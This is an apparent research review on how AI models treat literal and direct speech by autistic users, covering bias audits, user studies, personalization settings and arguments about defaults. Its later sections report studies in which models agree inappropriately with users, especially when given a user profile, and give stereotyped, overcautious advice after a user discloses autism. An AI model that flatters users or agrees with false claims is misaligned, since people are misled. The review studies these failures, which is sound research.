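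Both exercises encouraged stereotypes to some extent. A model that has to rewrite an argument because one person is autistic must make autism matter somehow, and several questions to the simulated students were directly about its effects. The 15-point gap in reported difficulties is more persuasive because that question didn't mention autism. But the simulation didn't test another label for comparison, such as "shy" or "new to the college," which might also have led the model to report more trouble. Conversations within a run also built on each other, so the answers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

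These stereotypes are a separate problem from the one-sided judgment of direct speech. An assistant trained to describe autistic people respectfully could still fault an unlabeled speaker for saying "Yes, I checked." Stereotypes matter most to users who tell an assistant they are autistic, because the disclosure can change the advice they get.

### How the assistant itself talks

An assistant may mark down bluntness in other people without being indirect itself. The best evidence on how assistants themselves speak comes from Zhao and Hawkins, who compared human and machine-written feedback on performances. Each scene gave the speaker the goal of being informative, kind or both, or gave no goal. Other language models labeled the politeness strategies in the 1,248 pieces of feedback, and the researchers checked the labels.

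Both people and models used more praise and other ways of building rapport when the performance was better, but only people also hedged less and spoke more directly. The overall difference in strategies was small but statistically significant. Zhao and Hawkins warn that a listener could take hedged praise as less positive than the speaker meant. That risk may be greater for someone who takes "I think this is quite strong" as an expression of doubt.

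In the version of the test with eight fixed answers, the models sometimes chose softened criticism where people who wanted to be informative would say "It was bad." But when GPT-4o had no stated goal, its answers had a correlation of 0.99 with those it gave when told to be informative, and only 0.31 with those it gave when told to be kind. How indirect an assistant is therefore depends on the model and on whether it writes freely or chooses from fixed answers.

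The models hedged their praise more than the people in the comparison group, who came from a general online panel. "Neurotypical," a common word for non-autistic, is therefore an imperfect description of an assistant's manner. If an autistic reader finds such praise hard to interpret, many non-autistic readers may find it odd too.

Assistants also adjust to how the user talks. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) begins with a study of 30 people who followed recipes with a chat assistant secretly operated by a person. Sixteen of them were terse and efficient, often typing little more than "next." The study did not concern autism, and the result suggests that many people are direct with a machine.

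The researchers then simulated 18,000 cooking conversations, with one language model playing the cook in one of five styles and another playing the assistant. Terse cooks got the shortest replies. Compared with them, cooks who asked many engaged questions received 63–89% more words per recipe step, depending on the model, and 21–38% more facts, but 17–24% fewer facts per hundred words. Terse cooks could move to the next step after fewer questions, which may explain some of the difference in total facts. Elsweiler and colleagues suggest that assistants may disadvantage some styles of speech, though a user who wants short, dense answers may be happy with the terse replies. All three assistants were small open models, so larger ones may respond differently.

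### What autistic users report

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2024) analyze social media posts. In two other studies, autistic people were invited to try systems based on OpenAI's GPT-4. *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines advice about problems at work, and *TwIPS* (Haroon and Dogar, 2024) tests a messaging app.

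| Study | Sample | Limits on whom it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3,984 posts on Reddit, X and Tumblr, from January 2023 to September 2025 | Nobody verified that the writers were autistic, and the posts favor fluent people who are comfortable with technology |
| Carik and colleagues | 1,653 Reddit posts, comments and replies, from November 2022 to January 2024 | Only about 400 came from autism communities; the others concerned ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety |
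| Jang and colleagues | 11 autistic workers | Very small group, discussing problems at work |
| Haroon and Dogar | 8 autistic adults aged 18 to 44 | One US university; all texted very often, and four had no formal diagnosis |

None of these samples can show how common an opinion is among autistic people. Ma and colleagues searched only for posts that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, then used GPT-4o-mini to discard irrelevant ones. They note that a chatbot may have written or edited some of the posts. Carik and colleagues collected material from 61 communities, but the entries they coded came from 27 of them.

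Of the 239 distinct benefits that Ma and colleagues coded in the posts they studied, 86 (36%) involved translation between autistic and non-autistic styles, more than in any other category. The share of users who reported such benefits may differ. People pasted confusing messages into ChatGPT to find out what the sender was implying, and had it soften their own drafts. One user wanted to tell a colleague that three messages in a week had produced only vague promises, and ChatGPT turned this into a calm request for the colleague to take the lead. Carik and colleagues also found people using ChatGPT to translate in both directions.

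Many users liked being able to be direct with the assistant. One person wrote, "It won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly," and found it refreshing not to have to mask. Others turned to ChatGPT during a crisis or asked it the same thing repeatedly because they didn't want to exhaust the people close to them. Participants in the workplace study also liked being able to ask questions without fear of reprisal.

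In that study, each of the 11 participants described their own social difficulties at work to two apparent chatbots. One was GPT-4 with added instructions, and the other was a person posing as a chatbot. Nine participants preferred GPT-4, and nine wanted to keep using it for advice. A counselor and job coach who specialized in neurodivergent clients then reviewed the replies. She saw value in having help available at any time, but thought GPT-4 made unfounded assumptions, including that the user was not autistic. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* (2024) gives the example of a participant who asked how to make friends. The chatbot suggested walking up to people and starting to talk, which one of the researchers said an autistic person usually isn't comfortable doing.

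TwIPS had three features that bear on literalness and directness. Interpret explained the tone and meaning of an incoming message, including sarcasm, figures of speech and emojis. Preview predicted how the recipient would react to the user's draft and flagged the draft if it was blunt. Suggest offered a softer version of a flagged draft. Participants tried the features in two conversations with an imaginary friend, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like to keep using each one. Interpret averaged 6.25, Preview 5.88 and Suggest 5.13.

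Participants often agreed that the softer version was kinder, but several said that it also removed what they wanted to say. One participant drafted a message asking whether inviting other people to a party was necessary. Suggest replaced it with an open question about whether to keep the party small or invite everyone, which removed the writer's preference for a small group. Preview flagged another participant's message as something that might seem dismissive because it expressed a dislike of dealing with large groups. The participant answered that this was the whole point.

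Most of these participants tried to be clear and direct because extra words gave people more to misinterpret, but some preferred to be gentler with strangers or during a disagreement. Two felt acknowledged and cared for when Preview praised a message as understanding or conscientious, so an assistant that gave every autistic user blunt replies without praise would have disappointed them.

Complaints about assistants also appear in the social media studies. Carik and colleagues report that some users found replies "overly neurotypical" because they failed to capture how the users thought, and that others rewrote their prompts to get more suitable answers. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* calls this a frequent problem, but Carik and colleagues attribute the complaint only to some users. The complaint concerns ways of thinking in general, so it is only indirect evidence that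 users wanted plainer replies.

Some people who relied on ChatGPT as a translator came to regret it. One could no longer send an email without asking it what to say, and described the result as "the ultimate masking." Others criticized it for affirming too much. When someone proposed using ChatGPT to diagnose autism, another user warned that it "is coded to agree with you."

### Why users value an assistant that faults their style

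One reason may be that users ask for an explanation, whereas the auditors asked for a judgment. An assistant can explain that "Did you check if there are any tickets left?" is probably a request for the number of tickets only if it represents the same expectation that makes "Yes, I checked" look inadequate. A model that had learned nothing about non-autistic norms would be fairer to the literal speaker, but it couldn't explain to autistic users what non-autistic speakers mean.

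The TwIPS ratings fit this explanation. The same participants were most enthusiastic when GPT-4 explained other people's messages and least enthusiastic when it rewrote their own. But the gap was only about one point among eight people, and seven of them wanted to keep all three features. They also rated Interpret's accuracy at 6.5 out of 7, but in the second conversation GPT-4 had written Ben's messages as well as explaining them, and it might explain a human sender's messages less accurately.

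A different explanation is that users compare assistants with people, who get tired, take offense or gossip at work. Many of the posts support this. It can't fully explain the workplace study, though, because participants thought both of their advisers were chatbots, neither of which seemed likely to take offense, and most still preferred GPT-4. They must have liked something about its replies, possibly their speed or detail. Park and colleagues, summarizing that study, mention the model's courteous and clear communication. If courtesy was part of the appeal, at least some autistic participants liked the polite manner that other users find excessive.

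Selection probably explains part of the enthusiasm online. People who depend on ChatGPT have more reason to write about it than people who tried it once and found it useless. But critics post too, and some in the sample had given up ChatGPT for ethical reasons. Selection is also a weaker explanation for the preference of nine out of 11 workers, although people who volunteer to try a chatbot may already like the idea.

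Users may also approve of the assistant because they have accepted the standard it uses to correct them. The job coach worried that participants were accepting potentially harmful advice. Ma and colleagues argue that each successful email written by ChatGPT can reinforce a user's belief that their natural voice is inadequate. Users would then be satisfied with a biased assistant because it helps them meet non-autistic expectations. Yet the TwIPS participants readily objected when a suggestion hid their opinions, so they were far from fully accepting the standard. The coach's view is also one professional's judgment, and the workers may have understood their own needs better.

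The difference between explaining and judging accounts for most of the evidence, and the unreliability of other people is another important reason. Neither explanation shows that the audits were wrong. The studies used different models, and none asked autistic users what they thought of GPT-4o's verdicts on the 300 dialogues.

Praise for translation could also mislead a developer who collects users' votes as preference data. An autistic user who votes for a softened email to a colleague may still want blunt comments on their own cover letter. A reward model trained on that vote could learn to prefer soft wording only in messages for other people, since its input includes the user's request, but it could also learn to prefer softer text in general.

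For now, most of the translation helps autistic people adapt to non-autistic people. One TwIPS participant wanted an app to rewrite non-autistic people's messages in direct language, and another said non-autistic people needed to "meet me halfway." *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to help non-autistic people understand autistic forms of expression and how their own behavior affects the conversation.

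## Trials of fitting replies to the individual user

Autistic users disagree about how an assistant should talk to them, and one person may want blunt comments on a draft but a gentle email for a colleague. No fixed manner can suit every user and task. An assistant could adapt its literalness to the individual user in four ways.

| What the assistant goes by | How it handles "Can you delete the old drafts?" |
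|---|---|
| A setting the user chooses | The user has saved the instruction "Answer my questions before acting on them," so the assistant confirms that it can delete the drafts and waits. |
| A disclosed identity | The user has mentioned being autistic, and the assistant guesses from this how they mean the message. |
| Past conversation | The user has always meant "Can you…?" as a request, so the assistant deletes the drafts. |
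| The user's answer to a question | The assistant replies, "Yes. Shall I delete all twelve now?" |

A saved instruction is explicit, but the user has to think of it in advance. A user can disclose a diagnosis in a few words, but the assistant then has to guess how its replies should change. Learning from past conversations takes no effort from the user, though the assistant may learn the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Asking the user is the most reliable method, but it interrupts the conversation.

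### What current assistants let users set

ChatGPT offers many ready-made styles. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also describes separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, which users can set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI introduced these controls in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Choosing less warmth is supposed to make the tone more neutral without making replies shorter or less complete.

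OpenAI also lets users choose a base style: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. It recommends Candid for feedback on drafts "where sugarcoating would get in the way," and Efficient for people who want "direct, fast, unambiguous instructions."

None of these controls sets literalness, and OpenAI's sample replies show that a plain style can be less literal than a chatty one. In one sample, a user writes, "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" The Friendly reply begins with "Probably," and the Professional reply includes a clear yes. The Efficient reply says that an hour's silence is not unusual and that the user can't conclude anything from it, but it doesn't answer yes or no.

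The base styles also combine habits that a user might want separately. Only Friendly's description mentions clarifying questions, so a user who picks that style for the questions also gets a "warm and chatty" manner.

When a user asks ChatGPT for an email or a résumé, it is supposed to follow the request and its context rather than the base style, so someone who chooses the Candid style can still get a gentle email to a colleague. Saved memories, such as a preference for serious replies, may also override the base style.

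Users who want to control how literally an assistant takes their requests can write an instruction such as "When I ask whether you can do something, answer before you do it." OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) presents custom instructions as a way to tell ChatGPT how to respond. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide instructions and separate ones for individual projects. According to *Styles are moving to skills*, Anthropic is also removing most of Claude's ready-made styles (Concise, Explanatory and Formal) and turning users' own styles into skills, which they switch on with a typed command.

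Google's assistant, Gemini, also accepts written instructions. In September 2026, Google (2026) announced that users' saved instructions would apply across more of its Workspace office apps. But Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* states that these do not sync with instructions in the Gemini app, so a user who wants literal answers in both has to save the instruction in each.

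Gemini also has an optional feature, described in Google's *Personal Intelligence*, that uses past chats, custom instructions and connected apps such as Gmail when they seem relevant to a request. Google's examples involve tasks like planning holidays and recommending books, not interpreting ambiguous messages.

The companies' help pages explain how to choose a setting but not how reliably the assistant follows it. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "will try" to follow the chosen setting.

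### When to ask about the old drafts

Whether an assistant should act, answer literally or ask depends on how likely each meaning is and how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that "Can you delete the old drafts?" is a request. The harm scores below are invented.

- Answering literally costs 1 if the user meant a request, because they have to write again.
- Deleting the drafts costs 3 if the user only meant a question, because the March draft contains a section missing from the final version.
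- Asking costs 0.3 whatever the user meant, because it takes an extra message.

The average cost is therefore *p* for answering literally, 3(1 − *p*) for deleting and 0.3 for asking.

| Chance that the user means a request | Answer literally | Delete | Ask | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.30 | Answer literally |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.30 | Delete |

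With these penalties, the assistant should answer literally when *p* is below 30%, delete when it is above 90%, and ask in between. At 80%, the user probably wants the drafts deleted, but a mistake would be serious enough to justify asking first.

An assistant can estimate *p* from a user's own history. Suppose it starts at 80% and gives that estimate as much weight as five observed messages. Then

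*p* = (4 + past "Can you…?" messages meant as requests) ÷ (5 + all past "Can you…?" messages)

If one user has sent 45 such messages and meant every one as a request, *p* is 49 ÷ 50, or 98%, and the assistant should delete the drafts. If another has sent 15 and meant every one as a question, *p* is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, and the assistant should answer literally. Just six requests in a row or nine questions in a row are enough to change the best reply. The two users should get different replies to the same message, although the assistant has no label for either of them.

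Labeling a user as autistic might not change the reply. Suppose 60% of these messages from autistic users are requests, compared with 80% from other users. Both figures fall between 30% and 90%, so the assistant should ask in either case. The label would matter only if it moved *p* out of that range. There is little reason to expect such a large shift for a stock phrase like "Can you…?", since autistic people generally understand conventional requests well.

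People also differ in how much a question bothers them, so fitting replies to a user includes deciding how often to ask. Some autistic people consider a confirming question polite. If the annoyance of being asked is scored at only 0.1 for such a user, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is between 10% and about 97%. For someone who finds questions tiresome, the score might be 0.6, and the range shrinks to between 60% and 80%.

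A developer can also reduce the need to guess by making actions reversible. If the user can restore deleted drafts from a folder, the harm of a mistaken deletion might fall from 3 to 1. The assistant should then delete the drafts whenever *p* is above 70%.

A user's history is harder to interpret than the formula suggests. When the assistant asks "Shall I delete all twelve now?" and the user agrees, the user may have wanted this from the start or may have got the idea from the offer. Counting every yes as a request would gradually teach the assistant to act too readily. A habit with one kind of task also may not carry over to another, so 45 requests to delete drafts are weak evidence about what the user means by "Can you email my manager?"

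Measuring how an assistant's literalness affects users would take a trial that varied it and recorded misunderstandings and satisfaction. Three recent experiments on personalization instead varied the weight given to a person's taste in layout, the disclosure of autism, and a stored user profile. They give some idea of how much a developer can learn about one person and what can go wrong.

### Learning one person's taste

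Movva and colleagues tested whether a few choices are enough to reveal an annotator's taste. They used the Community Alignment dataset and the feature on which its annotators differed most, a preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. In simplified form, they took the formula from their audit of preference datasets and gave each annotator a separate weight for this feature:

chance that annotator *a* chooses reply A = logistic(α + β*ₐz* + γ*d*)

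Here *z* is how much more reply A uses paragraphs than reply B does, and the term with *d* again adjusts for length. The weight β*ₐ* is positive for someone who favors paragraphs and negative for someone who favors lists.

The researchers first fitted a general model to the half of the annotators who had judged the fewest conversations. For each remaining annotator, they estimated a weight, β*ₐ*, using one to 16 conversations and starting from the average weight. When there are few conversations, the estimate stays close to the average, so one unusual choice can't change it much. The researchers then predicted each annotator's choices in other conversations.

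They scored the predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"). Given one comparison in which an annotator chose reply A and another in which the annotator chose reply B, AUC is the chance that the model gave A better odds in the first than in the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that always gets the order right scores 1.

Using each annotator's own weight raised AUC by up to 1.1 points (0.011) with 16 conversations, meaning the model correctly ordered about one more pair of comparisons in a hundred. The gain was statistically significant and grew with the number of conversations. It was small, but it came from adjusting one feature, which can help only when two replies differ in layout.

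When the researchers had only a few conversations, they got larger gains by choosing ones in which the replies differed sharply in layout. A developer could do the same for literalness by showing a new user a few pairs of replies in which one is clearly more literal than the other. However, better predictions do not guarantee more satisfied users, and the researchers did not test whether annotators liked replies written to fit their estimated taste.

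Movva and colleagues deliberately limited which features their model could adapt to each user. A model without such limits will use whatever predicts a user's choices, including a preference for replies that flatter them or share their politics. If only the weight on layout can change, a user who prefers paragraphs can get them while the weight on agreement stays the same for everyone. The researchers acknowledge that unrestricted methods may predict choices better, but those methods make it hard to see what the model has learned about a person.

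Adapting how literally an assistant interprets its user is riskier than adapting layout. An unwanted bulleted list is at worst annoying, but an assistant that wrongly learns to treat questions as requests may delete files. A developer could let literalness adapt freely in conversation but require confirmation before any action that is hard to undo.

Each user makes few choices, so a developer may need to learn from the choices of other users with similar tastes. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built a test for such methods from about 10,000 messages, each with eight replies from leading models. They simulated users by mixing the scores of ten reward models in random proportions, so each had a distinct combination of tastes.

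For comparison, Zollo and colleagues gave one reward model 1,000 short descriptions of people and had it choose replies for each person. These preferences were only about half as diverse as those of the mixed users. A majority of the described users preferred the same reply for nearly 90% of messages, compared with about half of messages for the mixed users. A description such as "autistic" might similarly hide differences among the people it covers. But the study did not compare these results with the choices of real people, who may be less varied than the random mixtures.

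### Telling an assistant about autism

Someone who wants plainer replies might tell the assistant that they are autistic. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how this disclosure changes the advice language models give. They identified 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research, such as being introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma for each. In the introversion dilemma, a tired user asks whether to join coworkers for drinks or politely decline.

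Six models from 2024 and 2025 each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, 1,440 in total. Each model then answered every variation ten times under each of four conditions: with the stereotypical trait stated, with the opposite trait stated, with autism disclosed, and with nothing added. This produced about 345,000 replies.

The researchers measured the effect of disclosure by how often a model recommended a given option:

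gap = difference between the two rates ÷ the higher rate

Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 74% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time when they didn't. The table shows the four kinds of situation in which disclosure had the most consistent effect.

| Situation | Advice that became more common | Largest gap | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
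| A social invitation | Decline | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 6 of 6 |
| A choice between a favorite and something new | Stay with the favorite | 0.73 (DeepSeek-V3) | 6 of 6 |
| A possible date | Stay home | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) | 5 of 6 |
| A possible confrontation | Let it go | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 5 of 6 |

Across the six models, disclosure made advice to decline an invitation about 2.4 times as common. Overall, it significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

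Disclosure had very little effect on advice about the dilemma closest to directness, in which a user asked whether to tell a friend what they really thought of her boyfriend. No model had a gap above 0.06. Gemini became slightly more likely to recommend honesty and Qwen slightly less likely. The models changed their advice about whether to go out much more than their advice about how frank to be.

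Stereotypes explain only part of the shift. If a model treated "autistic" as another word for "obsessive," the two statements should have their largest effects in the same dilemmas. The correlation between their effects reached 0.60 for one model on choices between a favorite and something new, but the average over all the stereotypes ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. Disclosing autism also changed the advice about dating and confrontation, but these changes did not closely match the effects of the stereotypical traits.

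The audit doesn't show which advice was better. The users in the invitation dilemmas were often tired, so the usual advice to go may have been too pushy. Wohn, who is autistic, interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65, about how they saw the change. Each saw three charts of the results with a model's explanation, and three pairs of replies, each pair answering the same question with and without disclosure.

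Participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One "really appreciated" it because they didn't want advice that would push them into burnout. Another described the message as "Hold back, blend in, conceal, don't feel," and said it kept people safe without helping them be themselves. A reply that discouraged a user from asking someone out infuriated one participant, while another thought it made some sense. Some found the cautious advice helpful in one situation and patronizing in another.

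Their comments on style are more relevant to conversational norms. Several liked the replies written after disclosure because they were more specific, and one wanted advice for autistic users to be "more direct, straightforward, and just... more concise." Another complained that the ordinary replies offered "fluffy things rather than actionable things." But the question about Spock in the paper's title came from a participant angry at a reply that seemed cold. Another participant, who also found the replies after disclosure less upbeat, said that "little comfort words aren't horrible." Such a user may want specific advice with some warmth, and a single switch between a "neurotypical" and an "autistic" style would not offer both.

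Explanations softened some criticism. One participant saw a chart and assumed the model was condescending, then changed their mind after reading an explanation that cited the user's comfort. An explanation like this may have corrected a misunderstanding or made biased advice sound reasonable. The interviews can't show which happened, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its advice.

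Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, would still disclose autism when asking for personal advice. The one who said they wouldn't was worried about how disclosure might change the wording of replies. Others wanted more control, such as a menu for entering their own traits or a way to compare replies with and without disclosure.

Some preferred to describe a relevant trait instead of naming autism. One suggested telling the assistant that they were logical and struggled with social situations. Describing a trait may not avoid the problem, because stating a stereotypical trait or its opposite significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations. A user who mentions social difficulties to get clearer wording could also get advice to stay home. An instruction about wording alone, such as "Answer exactly what I ask," seems less likely to affect the advice, though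 Wohn and colleagues didn't test one.

In *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*, Petrova (2026) points out two limits of the audit: the models had to choose between two options, and the users disclosed autism in a single blunt sentence, whereas real users may explain their needs in detail. The researchers also chose which examples to show participants, and two participants never used language models. The interviews therefore show a range of reactions but not how common each one is.

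### Stored profiles and agreement

An assistant that remembers its users may also agree with them too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in which 953 synthetic users made questionable claims designed to draw agreement. They gave these messages to 14 models with and without background information, then measured inappropriate agreement as they had in their audit of preference data.

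| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of this user | +6.97 |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |
| This user's profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| This user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation that reveals a user's personality, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
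| A long technical conversation, with no profile | −1.45 |

A profile of someone else had little effect on agreement, so the increase with the user's own profile did not come just from having a profile in front of the message. Details about the user seem to have affected how much the models agreed. But a personal conversation also raised agreement, even when it came from a different user, so some of the effect may come from the conversation's social character.

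A matching profile raised the models' inappropriate agreement by about the same amount whether the user's claim had serious consequences (6.99 points) or moderate ones (6.94 points). The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

The effect was positive for all 14 models, but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer can therefore choose or train a model that becomes only slightly more sycophantic when it uses a profile, at least on this test.

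Even without a profile, the models inappropriately agreed with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and with 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. The two sets of messages may have differed in other ways, but the gap adds to the concern about assistants that mistake directness for being closed to disagreement.

The 6.97-point figure comes from a test in which the researchers wrote messages to draw agreement and placed a detailed, relevant profile directly before them. A real assistant's memory may be sparse or unrelated to the question, so the figure does not estimate how often personalized assistants mislead people. The researchers suggest that developers summarize profiles differently, or withhold them, when a user needs correction.

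An assistant would need to store much less than a profile to adjust how literally it interprets what a user says. A note such as "usually means 'Can you…?' as a question" contains nothing about the user's opinions, job or diagnosis, so it gives a model little to agree with. The experiment did not include notes this narrow, so their effect on sycophancy is unknown.

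## Arguments about the default and who should set it

An assistant has to answer a new user's first message before it knows anything about them, so even an assistant that adapts to its users needs a default. Experiments can show which users a default suits, but they can't settle whether a developer should favor the larger group, or whether the developer should make that choice at all. Those questions have to be argued, and an argument can fail because one of its factual premises is false or because it leads to a bad conclusion in a hard case.

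### What annotators are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority. In the first role, annotators try to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. In the second, they tell the designers something they don't already know, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive, so the designers have reason to listen even when the answer surprises them. In the third, they have a right to help decide how the assistant behaves, even when there is no correct answer. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this right, but thinks a representative group could if the company agreed to give it that power.

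Each role raises a different question about the same habit and calls for different people.

| Habit | Extension: trained raters | Evidence: people who can tell what someone meant or understood | Authority: a representative sample of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Does "I think" follow the company's rule for expressing doubt? | How sure did the reader think the assistant was? | How much doubt should an assistant voice on a contested question? |
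| Affirmation | Does the praise fit the company's chosen tone? | How good did the user think the letter was after reading the comment? | Should an assistant offer comfort to people who haven't asked for it? |
| Literalness | Did the assistant follow the company's rule on when to ask first? | What did the writer of "Can you delete the old drafts?" mean? | How much risk of an unwanted deletion is acceptable to save people a question? |

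A company that wants raters to apply its judgment should train them, test them on examples its designers have labeled, and drop those who often disagree with the labels. The same screening would spoil a study of how readers understand comments, because agreeing with the designers doesn't show that a rater knows how other people read a comment.

Coyne defends majority votes on factual questions by appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a group can be more reliable than its members. Suppose five annotators independently judge whether autistic readers would take a softened comment to mean that a problem is slight. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, because they are guessing from their own habits, the majority is right 32% of the time. Adding more annotators who guess the same way would make the majority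 even less reliable, so it would be much better to ask autistic readers what they understood.

Asking people to choose between two replies is a poor way to learn what they understood, because it records which reply they liked. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) adds that such comparisons tend to favor assertive replies. A developer could instead ask readers how sure the assistant seemed and compare their answers with how often it was right.

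A representative sample with authority over the default may repeatedly outvote the same minority. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when those who lose one vote can expect to win others. Autistic people who want plain, literal replies might lose the votes on hedging, praise and literalness. Coyne allows that a developer may need to weight votes by group, and notes a common view that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to qualify for representation.

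For tone, Coyne mostly favors extension, because no fact determines whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral and a company has a stake in how its product talks to people. The company may want evidence about what customers like, but Coyne sees no moral need for it to consult anyone else. This argument is convincing for emojis and exclamation marks, but less so for hedging and literalness, where the wrong norm can leave a reader with a false belief or cause a user to lose files. Coyne also says that whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on a community's standards. Softening criticism can be a matter of both house style and courtesy, so the framework seems to give two answers for it.

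Companies also have commercial reasons to choose a manner that keeps people talking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimizing replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for keeping users on the product when that doesn't benefit them. This commitment limits the company's aims, but the company still judges what counts as a benefit.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the right people for each. For comments on a cover letter, trained raters could check the house style, readers could report what they understood, and a representative sample could decide how to weigh clarity against comfort. Mixing these roles carelessly can mislead the public. For example, a company might drop the annotators who disagreed with its designers, then describe its assistant's manner as what people prefer. Coyne warns that responsibility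 may then appear to shift away from the company, although it has kept most of the control.

### When wording changes the message

Style is how an assistant words a correction, while substance is whether it gives the correction at all and how serious it makes the problem seem. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a particular reader would believe the same things after reading either version. By this test, "The second paragraph repeats the first. Cut it" and "Thanks for sharing this. The second paragraph repeats the first, so I'd cut it" differ only in style. The softened comment from the earlier example differs in substance for anyone who takes its words at face value, so the same change of wording can be a matter of style for one reader and of substance for another.

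A hedge can be a courtesy, or it can tell the user how sure the assistant is. Suppose an assistant has compared only the headings of the old drafts and is about 70% sure that the March draft contains a missing section. The user has told it to stop saying "I think." If it states the claim flatly, it follows the instruction but hides doubt that the user needs to know about before deleting anything. It could instead write, "There's about a 70% chance that the March draft contains the section. I compared only the headings." This keeps the information without using the phrase. If the assistant had read both documents in full, "I think" would be only a courtesy, and it could drop the phrase without losing information.

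*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to have. Claude should be tactful, but should not tell even the white lies that many people consider harmless, such as claiming to love a disappointing gift. Amanda Askell, the primary author, explained the distinction in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "It's actually OK ... to say something that's hard to hear," but "It shouldn't be harsh and mean." Because praise can also contain a claim, by this standard Claude may word a criticism gently but may not call a weak letter strong.

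OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company wants models to adapt their style to users' preferences. Users can also ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. An assistant following this rule could learn to give someone short replies, but not to agree with them just because they like agreement.

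People can still disagree about what counts as style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI removed principles such as "love humanity" and "be curious" when it retired style guidance. He regards these principles as values that affect more than wording.

Omissions are also hard to classify. A user who has just lost a job might ask only for encouragement about a cover letter. If an assistant truthfully names only what works, the user may conclude that nothing needs fixing. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to do a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. By the same reasoning, Claude could mention that it has left criticism for later.

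Misjudging how literally to take a request can change what an assistant does, not just how it words a reply, so literalness is not a question of style.

### One default for most people

The simplest policy is to give everyone the conversational style that suits the most people. The assistant doesn't need to know anything about individual users, and users can give each other advice because they all get the same behavior. The policy also works well for people who never open the settings, if most of them share the majority's tastes.

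Its weakness is that the same people may lose on every choice. For example, a soft default serves someone badly in several ways at once if they take words literally and want plain criticism without praise.

Supporters can reply that dissatisfied users are free to change the default. That is a fair answer for warmth or emojis, which ChatGPT lets people adjust, but literalness has no control of its own. And people who misread a softened comment without realizing it won't look for a setting to fix the problem.

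Xu and colleagues suggest a way to keep minority views visible when only one decision is possible. A court issues a single binding ruling but also records dissenting opinions. A developer could similarly publish how many annotators rejected the default and why, then offer the manner they preferred as an alternative. This would help minorities only if the annotator pool included them.

### A plain, explicit default

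With a plain default, the assistant would state requests, criticisms and doubts outright to every user. The best argument for this is that users who would have understood a hint lose little when the assistant is explicit, whereas users who don't pick up on a hint miss the message entirely.

Whether this justifies a plain default depends on how many people dislike plain wording. Suppose 5% of readers would miss a hint and the other 95% would find plain wording slightly unpleasant. Plain wording then does more good than harm only if missing the hint is more than 19 times as bad as the unpleasantness. If only a fifth of the other readers mind, the threshold falls to 3.8 times. A missed warning about deleting files could easily be that much worse, but a missed suggestion about a cover letter might not be.

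Some users want softer replies, including some of the autistic participants in the studies of assistants. If many non-autistic readers find plain replies rude, a plain default could just replace one group's norm with another's.

A developer can answer much of this objection by keeping the warmth and removing the ambiguity. For example, the feedback "Your opening works well. The second paragraph repeats the first, so cut it" contains specific praise and a correction that nobody is likely to miss. But it won't please people who consider indirectness itself polite, because an outright instruction leaves them less room to decline.

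### Fitting the manner to each user

If a model adapts to each user, an autistic user who wants comfort and a non-autistic user who wants bluntness can both get what they want without persuading a majority. The case for adapting is particularly strong on how literally to interpret users, because each user knows best what they meant.

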